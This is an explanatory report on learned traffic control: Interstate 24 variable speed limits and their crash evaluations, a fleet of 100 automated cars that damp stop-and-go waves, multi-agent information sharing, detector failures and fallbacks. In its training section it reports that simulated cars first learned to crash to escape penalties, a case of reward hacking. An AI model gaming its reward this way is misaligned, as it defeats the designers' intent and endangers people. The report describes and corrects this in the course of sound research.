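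The learned policy gave 14 percentage points more correct warnings without more false ones. Only the controllers in the rows with radar data ran on live input; the group calculated the last two rows afterwards. Better sensors would add about five points and separate limits for each lane about two more, but with twice as many false warnings.

The radar's coarseness probably explains many of the remaining misses. The system averages each reading over 90 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels 1.75 miles and passes three or four gantries. When the group scored the warnings against the radar data instead of the cameras, the policy appeared to be right 98% of the time, because the test then relied on the same coarse data as the policy.

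The policy also responded faster to unexpected jams, such as those after a crash. It lowered a limit less than a minute after the jam began, on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule. The traffic centre's own records of these events began more than nine minutes after the jams did. Some operators now check the nearby cameras when the limits drop unexpectedly.

### The crash figures

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that the crash rate fell by 26% and that secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, fell by 50%. The underlying results are less clear. The group compared the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after. They counted crashes that caused a jam visible in the radar data, and sorted them by whether a lowered limit was showing at the time. For the earlier year, they ran the algorithm on old radar data to find when it would have lowered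 the limits.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the limit was (or would have been) lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While the limit was at its maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% figure is probably the gap between the 14% fall and the 12% rise, since these results do not show a 26% fall. Total crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%.

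Even if the signs prevented crashes, the comparison can't show that the learned policy was responsible. The "after" year began in June 2023, but the policy controlled the signs only from 8 March 2024, for about 100 days of that year. The old rule controlled them for the rest. Zhang and colleagues pooled the two periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. Crashes had also fallen before the policy was deployed. TDOT (2023) counted 204 in the first two months of the signs, 25% fewer than the 272 in the same two months of 2022.

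The split between the first two rows is also fragile. It is based on the real signs after June 2023, but on a calculation from old sensor data for the year before. If the calculation marked slightly too many periods as lowered, or the real signs responded a little less readily, crashes would move between the rows even if nothing changed on the road. Moving 2.6 crashes a month would remove the whole 14% fall. The study also has no comparison road, so it can't separate the effect of the signs from changes in driving across the region.

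The two algorithms run in the same software, so TDOT could alternate them week by week and compare crashes, delays and speeds under each. That would separate the effect of the learned policy from the effect of the signs, although the test would need to run for a long time because crashes are rare.

### What later evaluations found

*AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, Gigax's notice for the system's first anniversary, reports 70 million decisions affecting 55 million trips. It repeats the 14% fall and 12% rise in crashes but omits the 26% figure.

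TDOT (2025) finished its own evaluation in July 2025. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), primary crashes fell by 7%, from 1,811 to 1,679 a year, and rear-end crashes by 10%, from 770 to 697. The 14% reduction in crashes that the summary's title attributes to the decision support system is the pooled figure for periods with lowered limits. The final software ran for less than ten months of the year and a half that the evaluation covers.

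Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, made the most careful attempt to allow for other causes. They used crashes on three other motorway stretches around Nashville to predict how many Interstate 24 would have had without the signs. Their model predicted 1,314 rear-end crashes and the road had 1,130, which is 14.0% fewer. Sideswipe crashes were 3.2% below the prediction, and crashes with only property damage were 3.8% below. They evaluated the signs as a whole, not the choice of algorithm.

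They report an 18.1% reduction in suspected serious-injury crashes, but their table shows 34 such crashes after the signs went live, against a prediction of 29. The percentage is correct only if the true count was 24. USDOT's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026) gives 18.1% as the reduction in all crashes. The text gives a 13.8% fall in secondary crashes, but the counts fell from 213 in two years to 174, which is 18.3%. Both figures are far below the 50% in the Vanderbilt study, which used a different method and one year of data each from before and after the signs went live.

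The yearly counts are more direct evidence about the learned policy, because it controlled the signs throughout the final year. Travel times are averages for the westbound rush hour.

| Year, July to June | Control of the signs | All crashes | Secondary crashes | Westbound trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | No signs | 1,502 | 116 | 26.1 |
| 2022–23 | No signs until 20 June | 1,468 | 97 | 29.7 |
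| 2023–24 | Rule, then learned policy from March | 1,503 | 78 | 32.5 |
| 2024–25 | Learned policy | 1,543 | 96 | 31.4 |

Secondary crashes rose from 78 to 96 in the first full year of the learned policy, almost back to the number in the year before the signs. Chance could produce a rise of this size, and the table doesn't adjust for growth in traffic. Still, the yearly counts don't support the idea that the learned policy prevents more crashes than the rule did. The better warnings in the June 2024 test may have prevented some crashes, but these data are too coarse to detect that.

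Gu and Han found that peak-hour delay per mile rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes westbound and from 1.02 to 1.11 eastbound between the year before the signs and the year after. Congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They suggest that the system's cautious settings are partly responsible, along with rising traffic. In the *MARVEL* simulations, every form of speed control lengthened the queues, which is consistent with this explanation. But westbound trips shortened by about a minute in 2024–25, after three years of increases.

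The evaluations differ most on value for money. Gu and Han estimate a return of $1.13 per dollar over ten years, counting only the savings from fewer crashes because delays had not fallen. The TDOT evaluation estimates $4.98 over 15 years, using a lower discount rate and including savings from reduced delay.

Most of the money went into equipment that any arrangement would have needed. USDOT's *The Total Cost to Deploy ITS Improvements Including Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) puts the project's cost at about $74.5 million. The decision support system accounts for $5.8 million, or 8%, and the rest paid for designing and building the roadside improvements. Drawing on the project, USDOT's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) recommends that engineers start developing a model only when the sensors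 are installed and supplying reliable data.

Besides warning drivers, speed limits might reduce delay. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) uses a traffic model and the camera data to estimate the effect of the best possible speed limits on a 5.6 km part of the same road. Over the days it covers, they could have removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay, or 58.5%. On 28 November, they would have raised the average speed in the upstream half from 44 to 65 km/h, while on a holiday there was nothing to gain. The deployed system is unlikely to come near this, because its speed-matching requirement ties the posted limits to current traffic speeds, and preventing a jam often requires slowing drivers before the road ahead looks busy.

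## One hundred cars with a central planner and local controllers

A fleet of 100 partly automated cars drove on Interstate 24 in the morning rush to smooth its stop-and-go waves, sixteen months before the learned policy began controlling the road's gantries. Recruited drivers steered while the cars controlled their own speed. A central server sent out target speeds, and a controller in each car determined how the car responded to them.

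The CIRCLES consortium, led by researchers at Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers universities, ran the test from 14 to 18 November 2022. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient.

### How a wave forms and how one car can damp it

A stop-and-go wave can start without a crash or a merge. One driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and eventually a driver further back stops. Cars then leave the front of the stopped group while others join the back, so the wave travels backwards along the road.

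Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, simulated human drivers with a standard formula for acceleration, the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed they would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap they want. Δv is how fast they are closing on that car, s₀ is the gap they leave when stationary, and T is the time gap they like to keep. The constants a and b set how hard they accelerate and brake.

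With the group's values, a driver at 20 metres per second settles 28 metres behind the next car. If that car slows to 18 metres per second, the driver brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared. With a gap of 57 metres, the driver would speed up instead. A long gap therefore makes braking unnecessary, but human drivers tend to close it.

An automated car can keep the gap open. Suppose the traffic ahead alternates between 5 and 15 metres per second, for ten seconds each. If the car holds a steady 10, its gap shrinks by 50 metres in each slow spell and grows by 50 metres in the next fast one. If it starts the slow spell with a gap of more than 50 metres, it never has to brake, and neither do the cars behind it. But to choose 10, it must know the average speed of traffic it hasn't reached yet.

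*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment that demonstrated the effect with 21 cars on a circular track. Within about 90 seconds, all the cars were speeding up and braking in a steady wave. The wave soon disappeared when one car switched to automatic speed control, and it came back when that car's driver took over again. Jang and colleagues report that one such controller cut the variance of speeds by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%.

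A single-lane ring road is an easy case because the same cars keep circulating and cannot change lanes. Even so, two of the three control methods in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) needed a target speed from outside the car. On Interstate 24, the central planner supplied the target speed.

### How the planner set its targets

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that combined two sources of data. INRIX, a commercial traffic service, gave one average speed across all lanes for each stretch of about half a mile. Its figures arrived every minute but were about three minutes old, and sometimes older. The project's own cars reported their speed and position every second, which gave fresh data for individual lanes.

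About once a minute, the planner went through these steps:

1. It used past INRIX data to predict current speeds, to make up for the delay.
2. It replaced the prediction with the cars' own reports wherever it had them.
3. At each point on the road, it set the target to the average speed over the stretch ahead.
4. Upstream of any standing bottleneck, it added a zone with lower targets.
5. It published the targets for every lane.

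The averaging in the third step needs no learning. If the next four half-mile stretches are moving at 60, 40, 20 and 40 mph and the planner averages all four, the target is 40. A car arriving at 60 would then slow down and open a gap before it reached the slowest traffic. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning only in the fourth step, to design the slow zone.

The three-minute delay matters because a traffic wave travelling backwards at 15 km/h covers 750 metres in that time, about the length of an INRIX stretch. A target that isn't corrected for the delay could therefore put the wave in the wrong place.

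Every car had access to the same set of targets, but cars at different points on the road read different values, and each car's controller could depart from its target. This differed from the common action used at Mainz.

### A network that sets the cruise control

The fleet included three car models, and the controller differed between them because the manufacturers give access to different data. Most of the cars were Nissan Rogues. In these, a small computer ran a neural network that chose the cruise control's maximum speed and one of three following gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds), as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel. The car's ordinary cruise control then accelerated and braked.

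The network received the car's speed, its current settings, the planner's target and a signal showing whether any vehicle was within about 80 metres ahead. It didn't receive the distance to that vehicle, although the underlying cruise control still used it. Leaving out the distance limited what the network could do, but it allowed the group to equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

The Toyotas used hand-written rules that commanded acceleration directly. At each moment, the controller calculated one acceleration to reach the target speed, one to anticipate the car ahead and one to stay safe, and applied the lowest.

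The Nissans had two networks. The one used below 60 mph also received the targets 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead. The other took over above 60 mph, because in simulation the low-speed network slowed free-flowing traffic from 72 mph to between 47 and 52 mph.

### Training one car for a fleet of a hundred

The group used the actor-critic method PPO to train the network in a simulator where only one car learned. This automated car followed a lead vehicle that replayed a journey researchers had recorded on Interstate 24, with 24 simulated human drivers behind, all in a single lane. The group then loaded copies of the network into the Nissans.

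The reward took several attempts. Simulated cars at first learned to crash, which ended their penalties. Some later versions saved fuel for the automated car but not for the traffic as a whole. Adding the fuel use of the 24 following cars to the reward fixed this. The final reward was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃E − c₄P,

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, E the average fuel use of the car and its followers, P a penalty when the gap is too short or too long, and c₁ to c₄ are weights. Without the penalty for long gaps, the cheapest solution would be to stop and burn no fuel. Caltrans, California's transport department, draws a similar lesson in *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*: a good controller has to obey the planner without falling too far behind traffic.

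The fuel term used information the car doesn't have on the road, since it can't measure how much fuel the 24 drivers behind it burn. In this respect, the method resembles centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), even though there was only one agent to train.

Training one car alone avoids non-stationarity, because no other car is learning at the same time. It can work here because in a single lane a car's driving affects only the vehicles behind it. The cars also don't have to divide up roles, as they do at a merge. They can all drive steadily, so copies of one network are enough. However, the copies meet somewhat different traffic from the car in training, since those further back follow traffic that the cars ahead have already smoothed.

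Jang and colleagues tested an earlier version of the controller in a line of 200 simulated vehicles, ten of them automated. Speeds varied less behind each successive automated car, and the whole line used 12.7% less fuel. The simulation had only one lane, though, and on a real motorway other drivers can move into the gaps.

The consortium then compared the candidates for the road test in a simulation with 4% automated cars. The table gives the change relative to traffic without automated cars. The ranges cover two versions of the planner and, for the hand-written controllers, six designs.

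| Simulated traffic | Fuel saved, learned controller | Fuel saved, hand-written controllers | Speed, learned controller | Speed, hand-written controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 3% | −1% to 5% | +9% | +3% to +8% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 17% to 23% | 5% to 15% | −2% | −1% to +8% |
| Free-flowing | 0% | 14% to 16% | 0% | −12% to −15% |

The learned controller was clearly best at saving fuel in a stop-and-go wave, but no better than the hand-written ones at a bottleneck. The hand-written controllers saved fuel in free-flowing traffic only by slowing everyone down. The group chose the controller using these same simulations, with very few recorded journeys, so the chosen controller's results are probably somewhat inflated.

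### Late data and planner failures

The planner did not work reliably until the last day, as the group's log of the week records:

| Day | Main fleet | Problems with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 Nissans on ordinary cruise control, 5 testing the network | Sent only default values, or nothing |
| Tuesday | Stayed off the road in bad weather, 8 cars testing | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 Nissans running the network | Offline for about 10 minutes |
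| Thursday | More than 80 Nissans running the network | Slow replies, or none |
| Friday | 100 Nissans running the network | None listed |

Thursday's failure came from a database query that took longer and longer to run as the data grew. The fix was to run the query periodically and store the result for all the cars, which made replies more than 100 times faster. (The count of 100 Nissans on Friday conflicts slightly with Lee and colleagues, who put three models in the fleet of 100.)

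When the planner was unavailable, each Toyota was meant to estimate a target speed from its own measurements. Jang and colleagues don't specify a similar fallback for the Nissans. A Nissan that lost contact with the planner might have kept its last target, used a default value or returned to ordinary cruise control.

The consortium also developed a network that needed no planner. The network learned to imitate a controller that had live downstream data, but it used only what the car itself could sense. Across ten simulated scenarios, the original controller saved 16.6% of energy and the network saved 14.5%. The consortium did not use the network in the main test, but the small difference suggests that it could have served as a backup.

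A late target could not easily cause a collision, because the Nissans' cruise control kept its own radar and braking. The network's speed setting also had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and then within 20 to 73 mph. Suppose traffic is moving at 30 mph and an old target of 65 mph leads the network to output 65. The limit reduces this to 35, and the cruise control still slows for the car ahead, so the car drives much as it would have with no planner.

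The limit protects less when the target is too low. If an old target of 20 mph reaches a car moving at 60, the setting can drop only to 45 at first, but it can keep dropping as the car slows until it reaches 20. Unless the driver intervenes, the cars behind then have to brake for no reason.

The Toyotas needed more protection, because direct commands bypass the manufacturer's safety system. Their safety rule was similar to the fail-safe in traffic simulators, and calculated the safe speed as

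v_safe = √(2b₁(h − s₀ + v_lead²/(2b₂))),

where h is the gap, s₀ a safety distance, v_lead the speed of the car ahead, and b₁ and b₂ the hardest braking of the two cars. With a 25-metre gap, a 5-metre safety distance, a lead car at 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared for both, the safe speed is 17.3 metres per second. Since the controller always applied the lowest of its three accelerations, a high target from the planner could not override this rule.

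### What the cameras recorded

Roadside cameras, which researchers later used to check the gantries' warnings, recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, often several for the same vehicle. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the project's own summary, reports that the automated cars made up about 5% of traffic and that they smoothed waves and reduced fuel use for all vehicles.

The routes suggest a slightly lower share. Two thirds of the drivers looped along 7.2 miles of road in two of the lanes. If half of them were heading towards Nashville at any moment, each lane had one automated car about every 690 metres. At speeds of 10 to 20 metres per second, that is roughly 3% to 5% of the vehicles in those lanes. The drivers were not assigned to the first lane.

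To look for an effect, Jang and colleagues grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest automated car, using data from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 am. Vehicles close behind an automated car had lower average speeds, less variation in speed and lower fuel use per second than vehicles further back. Using Friday's data, they also compared how widely speeds and accelerations were spread among slower vehicles. Their measure of spread is proportional to the square of the area that the data cover on a chart of speed against acceleration. It was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind an automated car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind, so the area was about 16% smaller near the automated cars.

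These patterns would be expected if the cars damped waves, but they have another possible cause. Automated cars bunch together in slow, dense traffic, so the vehicles close behind one are more likely to be in a queue. Those far from any automated car may come from a mixture of queues and free-flowing traffic, which would make their speeds vary more. Monday's data could test this, because more than 80 of the same cars used ordinary cruise control that day. If the same pattern appeared on Monday, the learned controller could not be its cause.

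Fuel use per second is the wrong measure of savings because slower cars take longer to cover each kilometre. If a car burns 1 gram of fuel per second at 15 metres per second and 0.85 grams per second at 12, slowing down cuts its fuel use per second by 15% but raises its fuel use per kilometre by 6%.

The fuel figures are also model estimates, based on each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. The average camera track lasted only 18 seconds, too short to follow a vehicle through a whole wave. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a Berkeley blog post, reports fuel savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars, an estimate that depends on the same kind of data.

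Comparisons between days are weaker still. Jang and colleagues write that traffic differs too much from day to day for such a comparison to measure the energy effect, and that they can't know what would have happened without the automated cars. They nevertheless compare Friday with Tuesday, when the weather was bad, and find fewer extreme combinations of speed and acceleration on Friday. They also write that speeds varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday, but the standard deviation in their chart caption for Friday is higher than the one for Tuesday.

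*Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers*, also from the consortium, reports that one automated car reduced swings in speed during the same week's rush hour. That car used hand-written rules, so the result supports the idea of damping waves with a few cars but is not evidence that learning improves on such rules. A firmer test of the learned controller would switch the whole fleet between the network and ordinary cruise control at random times each morning and compare fuel use per kilometre.

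## What shared information is worth, and what happens when it fails

The 100 cars on Interstate 24 relied on a central planner whose data came late or not at all on some days, but the test did not measure what the planner's information was worth. *OPTIMA* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of shared information more directly, in simulation, by training 40 automated cars to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights, with and without a channel that pooled the cars' information as they drove.

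### Forty cars at a junction without lights

Each car steered, accelerated and braked for itself, using simulated lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and data about its own motion and lane. Crashed cars stayed on the road as obstacles, whereas many simulators remove them. Cars received rewards for progress, speed and arrival, and penalties for hitting another car or leaving the road.

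In the first version, centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), each car acted on its own observations. In the second, centralised training with centralised execution (CTCE), the cars pooled their hidden variables, the numbers a neural network calculates between its input and output. Each car's action therefore depended partly on what the other cars had detected, though the cars could still act differently. On a real road, this pooling would need a radio link at every step.

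The table gives averages over 100 test runs. Its last two columns show cars that acted on their own observations but trained with a different reward.

| Result per run | Own observations | Pooled hidden variables | Own observations, distance penalty | Own observations, distance penalty and right-of-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that arrived | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Collisions | 31.4 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 12.6 |
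| Times a car left the road | 14.4 | 10.3 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| Average speed | 4.11 | 3.64 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Steps until the last car arrived | 479 | 535 | 498 | 492 |

Pooling information cut collisions by 10% and departures from the road by 28%. The cars also drove 11% more slowly, and the last one arrived 12% later. Du and colleagues conclude that the cars drove more cautiously with pooling. Slower driving could explain the fall in collisions, and the experiment can't rule this out because it didn't include unconnected cars driving equally slowly.

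The pooled version also had more cars in the middle of the junction at once, 6.3 on average against 5.7. The paper suggests this may be a sign of better coordination, but cars there moved 15% more slowly, so each stayed longer, which raises the count even without better coordination.

Changing the reward achieved much more than pooling did. One change was a distance penalty, which applies when another car is less than 5 metres ahead. At a distance of d metres it equals −0.5 × (5 − d)/5, or −0.3 at 2 metres. This penalty halved collisions without any radio link, although cars left the road more often. The other change was a right-of-way rule, which doubles the collision penalty for the car at fault and removes it for the other car. With both changes, collisions fell by 60% and speed by only 3%.

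No version combined pooling with the better reward, so pooling may add little when that reward is used. The paper reports the best model from each training run, and a 10% gap could be due to chance in training. Every car arrived in every version, but the cars were far from safe. Even the best version had about 13 collisions per run, though one pair of cars can account for several.

### What signals gain from sharing

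Signals gain more from information about the wider network when one event affects several of them in a row. *MPC-Based Emergency Vehicle-Centered Multi-Intersection Traffic Control* (2022) compared central and decentralised versions of model predictive control (MPC) on the same signals. MPC uses a traffic model to plan a few steps ahead, then plans again. In normal traffic, central control cut traffic density by 27% compared with a conventional system, and decentralised control cut it by 19%. When an emergency vehicle had to get through, density on its path fell by 48% under central control and by 30% under decentralised control.

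Sharing information between neighbouring signals can also help without a central controller. *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* compares signals that learn alone, signals that share observations with their neighbours, and signals that share both observations and rewards. Those that shared both did best, with 34.6% less delay than max-pressure control.

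More communication can also make control worse. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Representational Communication for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control* (2023), purely decentralised signals could struggle when traffic changed quickly, but signals that communicated constantly could also perform worse because unnecessary messages acted as noise.

### Is the centre a single point of failure?

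Donatus and colleagues warn that central control creates a single point of failure, but they cite another work for this and give no experiment. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control* likewise attributes low fault tolerance to central control without measuring it. The claim is true in the narrow sense that a stopped server sends no new commands, but how much harm this does depends on what the signals do next.

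Experiments that put a central and a decentralised traffic controller through the same failure are hard to find. *Stability of vehicular admission control schemes in urban traffic networks* (2026) comes closest to testing a server outage. It simulates a scheme that limits how many cars may enter each region of a city. Thirty minutes into the run, the researchers switched the scheme off in all regions for 90 seconds while cars entered three of them at the maximum rate. Density moved away from its target, and the scheme then came back on to restore it. The outage was very short, and the paper has no matching test in which only one region lost control.

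*Decentralized Thermal Control of Buildings* (2021) directly compared how five heating and cooling arrangements, from fully centralised to fully decentralised, handled the failure of one temperature sensor. The zone with the broken sensor ended up far from its target temperature under all five, but under fully decentralised control every other zone still reached its target. A fault may be harder to contain in traffic, because a badly timed signal can send a queue into the next junction within minutes.

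The travel times on the 16-signal grid give an estimate of how much server failures lengthen the average trip. That trip took 378 seconds under the central controller MADT, 402 under CoLight's cooperating signals and 523 under fixed timing. If the server is down 1% of the time and the signals switch to fixed timing whenever it is, the average trip takes 0.99 × 378 + 0.01 × 523 = 379.5 seconds. The server would have to be down about 17% of the time before CoLight did better on average, even if CoLight itself never failed.

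This estimate favours centralised control because it leaves out the queues that remain after the server recovers. Power cuts and storms can also take the server down when traffic is worst. But the calculation shows that the objection to a single server mainly concerns rare, severe events, and that the fallback matters more than the number of outages.

### Broken detectors

Detectors fail far more often than most simulations assume. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway loop detectors, in which 25% reported no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. Only about 53% of the expected measurements arrived (0.75 × 0.71).

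A learned controller with failing sensors can do worse than fixed timing, which uses no sensors. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) measured average travel times of 341 seconds under fixed timing, 300 under actuated control and 202 under a learned controller with working sensors. Under several kinds of sensor failure, the learned controller's time rose to between 223 and 437 seconds. Dropout, a training technique that randomly blanks out information so that a network can't depend on any one input, cut the time in one failure case from 315 seconds to 222.

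Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HALight*, ran a larger test on two simulated networks from Hangzhou. Each lane had a fixed chance of losing its detector for a whole hour. The controller then read zero cars in that lane, as if it were empty. All the learned controllers had a memory of past observations and trained with detectors missing. The table shows average travel times, in seconds, on 16 signals in heavy traffic.

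| Controller | All detectors | 10% missing | 20% missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 333 | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| One shared network, Q-learning | 304 | 317 | 360 | training failed |
| Separate networks, HAPPO | 305 | 363 | 367 | 392 |
| Separate networks, MAPPO | 305 | 313 | 314 | 317 |
| HALight: separate networks with messages between neighbours | 304 | 310 | 313 | 314 |

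With every detector working, the learned controllers performed almost identically. With data missing from a fifth of the lanes, fixed timing beat all four methods that used a shared network. Copying one network to every signal therefore has a drawback that does not appear in tests with perfect detectors. Hu and colleagues suggest that a separate network can adapt to the layout of its own junction, whereas a shared one learns average behaviour.

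Al Rafi and colleagues found less harm from the same kind of fault. They trained signals in one simulator with perfect data, then ran them in another with deliberate faults, on ten networks of one to 16 signals. Of the sensor problems tested, failed detectors did the least harm in the median case, and detectors that covered only a short stretch of road did the most. When detectors failed, even the best of six corrective methods often left the signals worse off than no correction. However, each result comes from a single training run.

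Some junctions never had detectors. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, estimated the traffic there and let the learned controller act on the estimates, which worked consistently at different rates of missing data. Pooled information clearly helps here. If the upstream signal has just released 20 cars and the next detector still reads zero a minute later, a system with both readings can conclude that the detector is broken, but a signal with only its own detector can't.

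### Late and lost messages

In HALight, each signal sends its neighbours eight numbers every ten seconds. Hu and colleagues trained the signals with perfect links, then degraded the links in tests on the same 16 signals with 40% of lane data missing. Losing up to half the messages, delaying them by up to 50 seconds, or sending them only every 50 seconds changed the average trip time of 314 seconds by less than about 0.6 seconds.

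This loss is surprisingly small given how much the messages seemed to help. HAPPO, which is roughly HALight without the messages, had trips 77 seconds longer than HALight's. But MAPPO, which also had no messages, had trips only 3 seconds longer. The messages may therefore have mainly made training more stable, so that the trained signals hardly needed them. Cutting every message would test this, but the experiment cut at most half.

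Delayed actions do far more damage than delayed messages. At some junctions, a countdown runs before the light changes, so the controller's choice takes effect only when it ends. Al Rafi and colleagues simulated delays of 20 to 60 seconds with a decision every 10 seconds, so two to six decisions were always waiting to take effect. Of all the problems they tested, these delays increased travel time the most in the median case. In 30 seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers 417 metres, more than the 400 metres between signals on the smaller Hangzhou network, so a green meant for one platoon may serve the gap behind it.

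Controllers that predicted the traffic at the moment their action would take effect removed most of the harm from delay, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds when the real one was up to 60. Training with the delay but without prediction helped much less. A central controller with a slow link receives measurements late and its commands also arrive late, so it would need this kind of prediction more than a signal that reads its own detectors would.

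Tests outside signal control also suggest that agents tolerate lost messages when they can act without them. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four robots still reached their goals without collisions when they could not communicate for 75% of a run, but they performed worse at 95%.

Cars that use radio links to follow each other closely have less margin for error. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) reviews earlier systems for such cars. Some centrally controlled designs can handle delayed messages but not a complete loss of the link. Others detect the loss and switch to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which uses the car's own sensors. This keeps the cars running, but less efficiently.

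### Faulty and hostile agents

Ding and Pournaras (2026) argue in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* that decentralised control suits transport, power and water networks better than centralised control. They write that the whole system may collapse if a central controller fails or an attacker takes it over. Under decentralised control, if one intersection or link fails, its neighbours can carry on using their own observations and whatever messages still arrive.

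The July 2026 paper is a position paper without experiments, and it uses traffic signals only as an illustration. It calls for future tests that include failed links, failed controllers and malicious attacks.

The argument also depends on a failing agent doing limited harm to the others. That is plausible if a signal stops working, but less so if it sends false information. In the learning method Ding and Pournaras describe, agents keep learning after deployment and combine their neighbours' network weights with their own, so a faulty or hostile agent's errors could spread from junction to junction. Signals that exchange nothing, or whose weights stay fixed after training, avoid this.

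Ding and Pournaras make a weaker case for decentralised training than for decentralised execution. Once copies of MPLight are running in the signal cabinets, they no longer need the centre that trained them, so its failure can't stop them. Decentralised training adds resilience only if the signals have to keep learning after a disruption. Ding and Pournaras expect this to be necessary, because a closed junction changes the traffic at all its neighbours.

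A central controller can also help against a hostile agent. In *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (2026), which simulates cooperating energy units, one malicious agent pushed the quality of the group's solution outside its permitted range. After the agent was detected, a central controller gave the others a new communication network that excluded it, and quality returned to normal. This works only if the agent is detected and the controller is trustworthy.

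Rules enforced in the roadside signal cabinet limit the harm from either source. Real signals enforce minimum green times, clearance intervals and fixed phase orders. Al Rafi and colleagues simulated such rules by ignoring any forbidden request and holding the current phase. The rules forbade up to 43% of phase changes in most of these tests, and more in the strictest one, yet they were among the least harmful of the problems studied. Like the safety guards on Interstate 24, they block illegal commands but allow harmful ones that are legal. A hostile central controller could still give a busy road the shortest legal green at every junction in the city, while a hostile signal controller could do so only at its own junction.

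### Beijing's AI signals

*19 Beijing Intersections Get AI Traffic Lights* (Beijing Daily, 2026) describes a system now running in Beijing's Haidian district that builds a three-dimensional picture of traffic from cameras and other roadside sensors. A large AI model analyses flows, queues and congestion and can produce about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. At a congested junction, the system extends the green by 1 to 15 seconds. At 13 of the 19 intersections, around Sidaokou, speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%.

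The larger system is in Chaoyang, where 62 intersections have joined since June 2026. Beijing Daily's *"AI Traffic Police" on Duty at 62 Intersections in Chaoyang* (2026) reports that five software agents split the work by stage (coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation) rather than by signal. The system combines data from navigation apps, roadside video and road maps, and can make upstream signals release cars in batches to avoid congesting the next road.

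Average delay at the main junctions fell by at least 15%, and by 30% at the junction that improved most. Stops on main roads fell by 25.2% after the system began to set green waves. On Chaoyang Road, an off-peak round trip past 58 signals now involves seven or eight stops instead of 18 or 19. That fall of about 60% is much larger than the average for main roads, so it is not typical of the system.

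Neither article mentions reinforcement learning, and conventional optimisation could do everything they describe, so they are evidence about AI-based signal control in general, not about learned policies. Neither gives figures for comparison roads, and Chaoyang's figures cover a period that includes the school summer holidays, when traffic may have been lighter anyway.

Both systems appear to pool data from many junctions and send out timings, which is close to centralised execution. In *"AI Traffic Police" on Duty*, a comment piece on the Chaoyang system, Beijing News (2026) warns that the system depends heavily on sensors and network links. It says the city needs a plan for people to take over and for a quick return to traditional control, to avoid widespread disorder if equipment fails, the network goes down or extreme weather strikes.

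### Three ways to fall back

Fixed timing is the simplest fallback, since it needs only a clock and a stored plan. Detector faults cannot affect it, and signals with synchronised clocks can still form green waves. However, it does not respond to current traffic. In Rodrigues and Azevedo's test, switching from the working learned controller to fixed timing would add 139 seconds to the average trip.

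A local rule, such as actuated control or max-pressure, responds to traffic without a server. In the same test, actuated control would save 41 of those 139 seconds. But a storm that cuts the network may also damage the detectors, so a local rule needs fixed timing as a backup.

When to switch to fixed timing depends on the controller. In the Hangzhou test, the shared network was better than fixed timing when data was missing from 10% of lanes but worse at 20%, while HALight was still better at 40%. A city would have to find this threshold for its own controller and then monitor how many detectors are working, which is difficult when a broken detector reports an empty lane.

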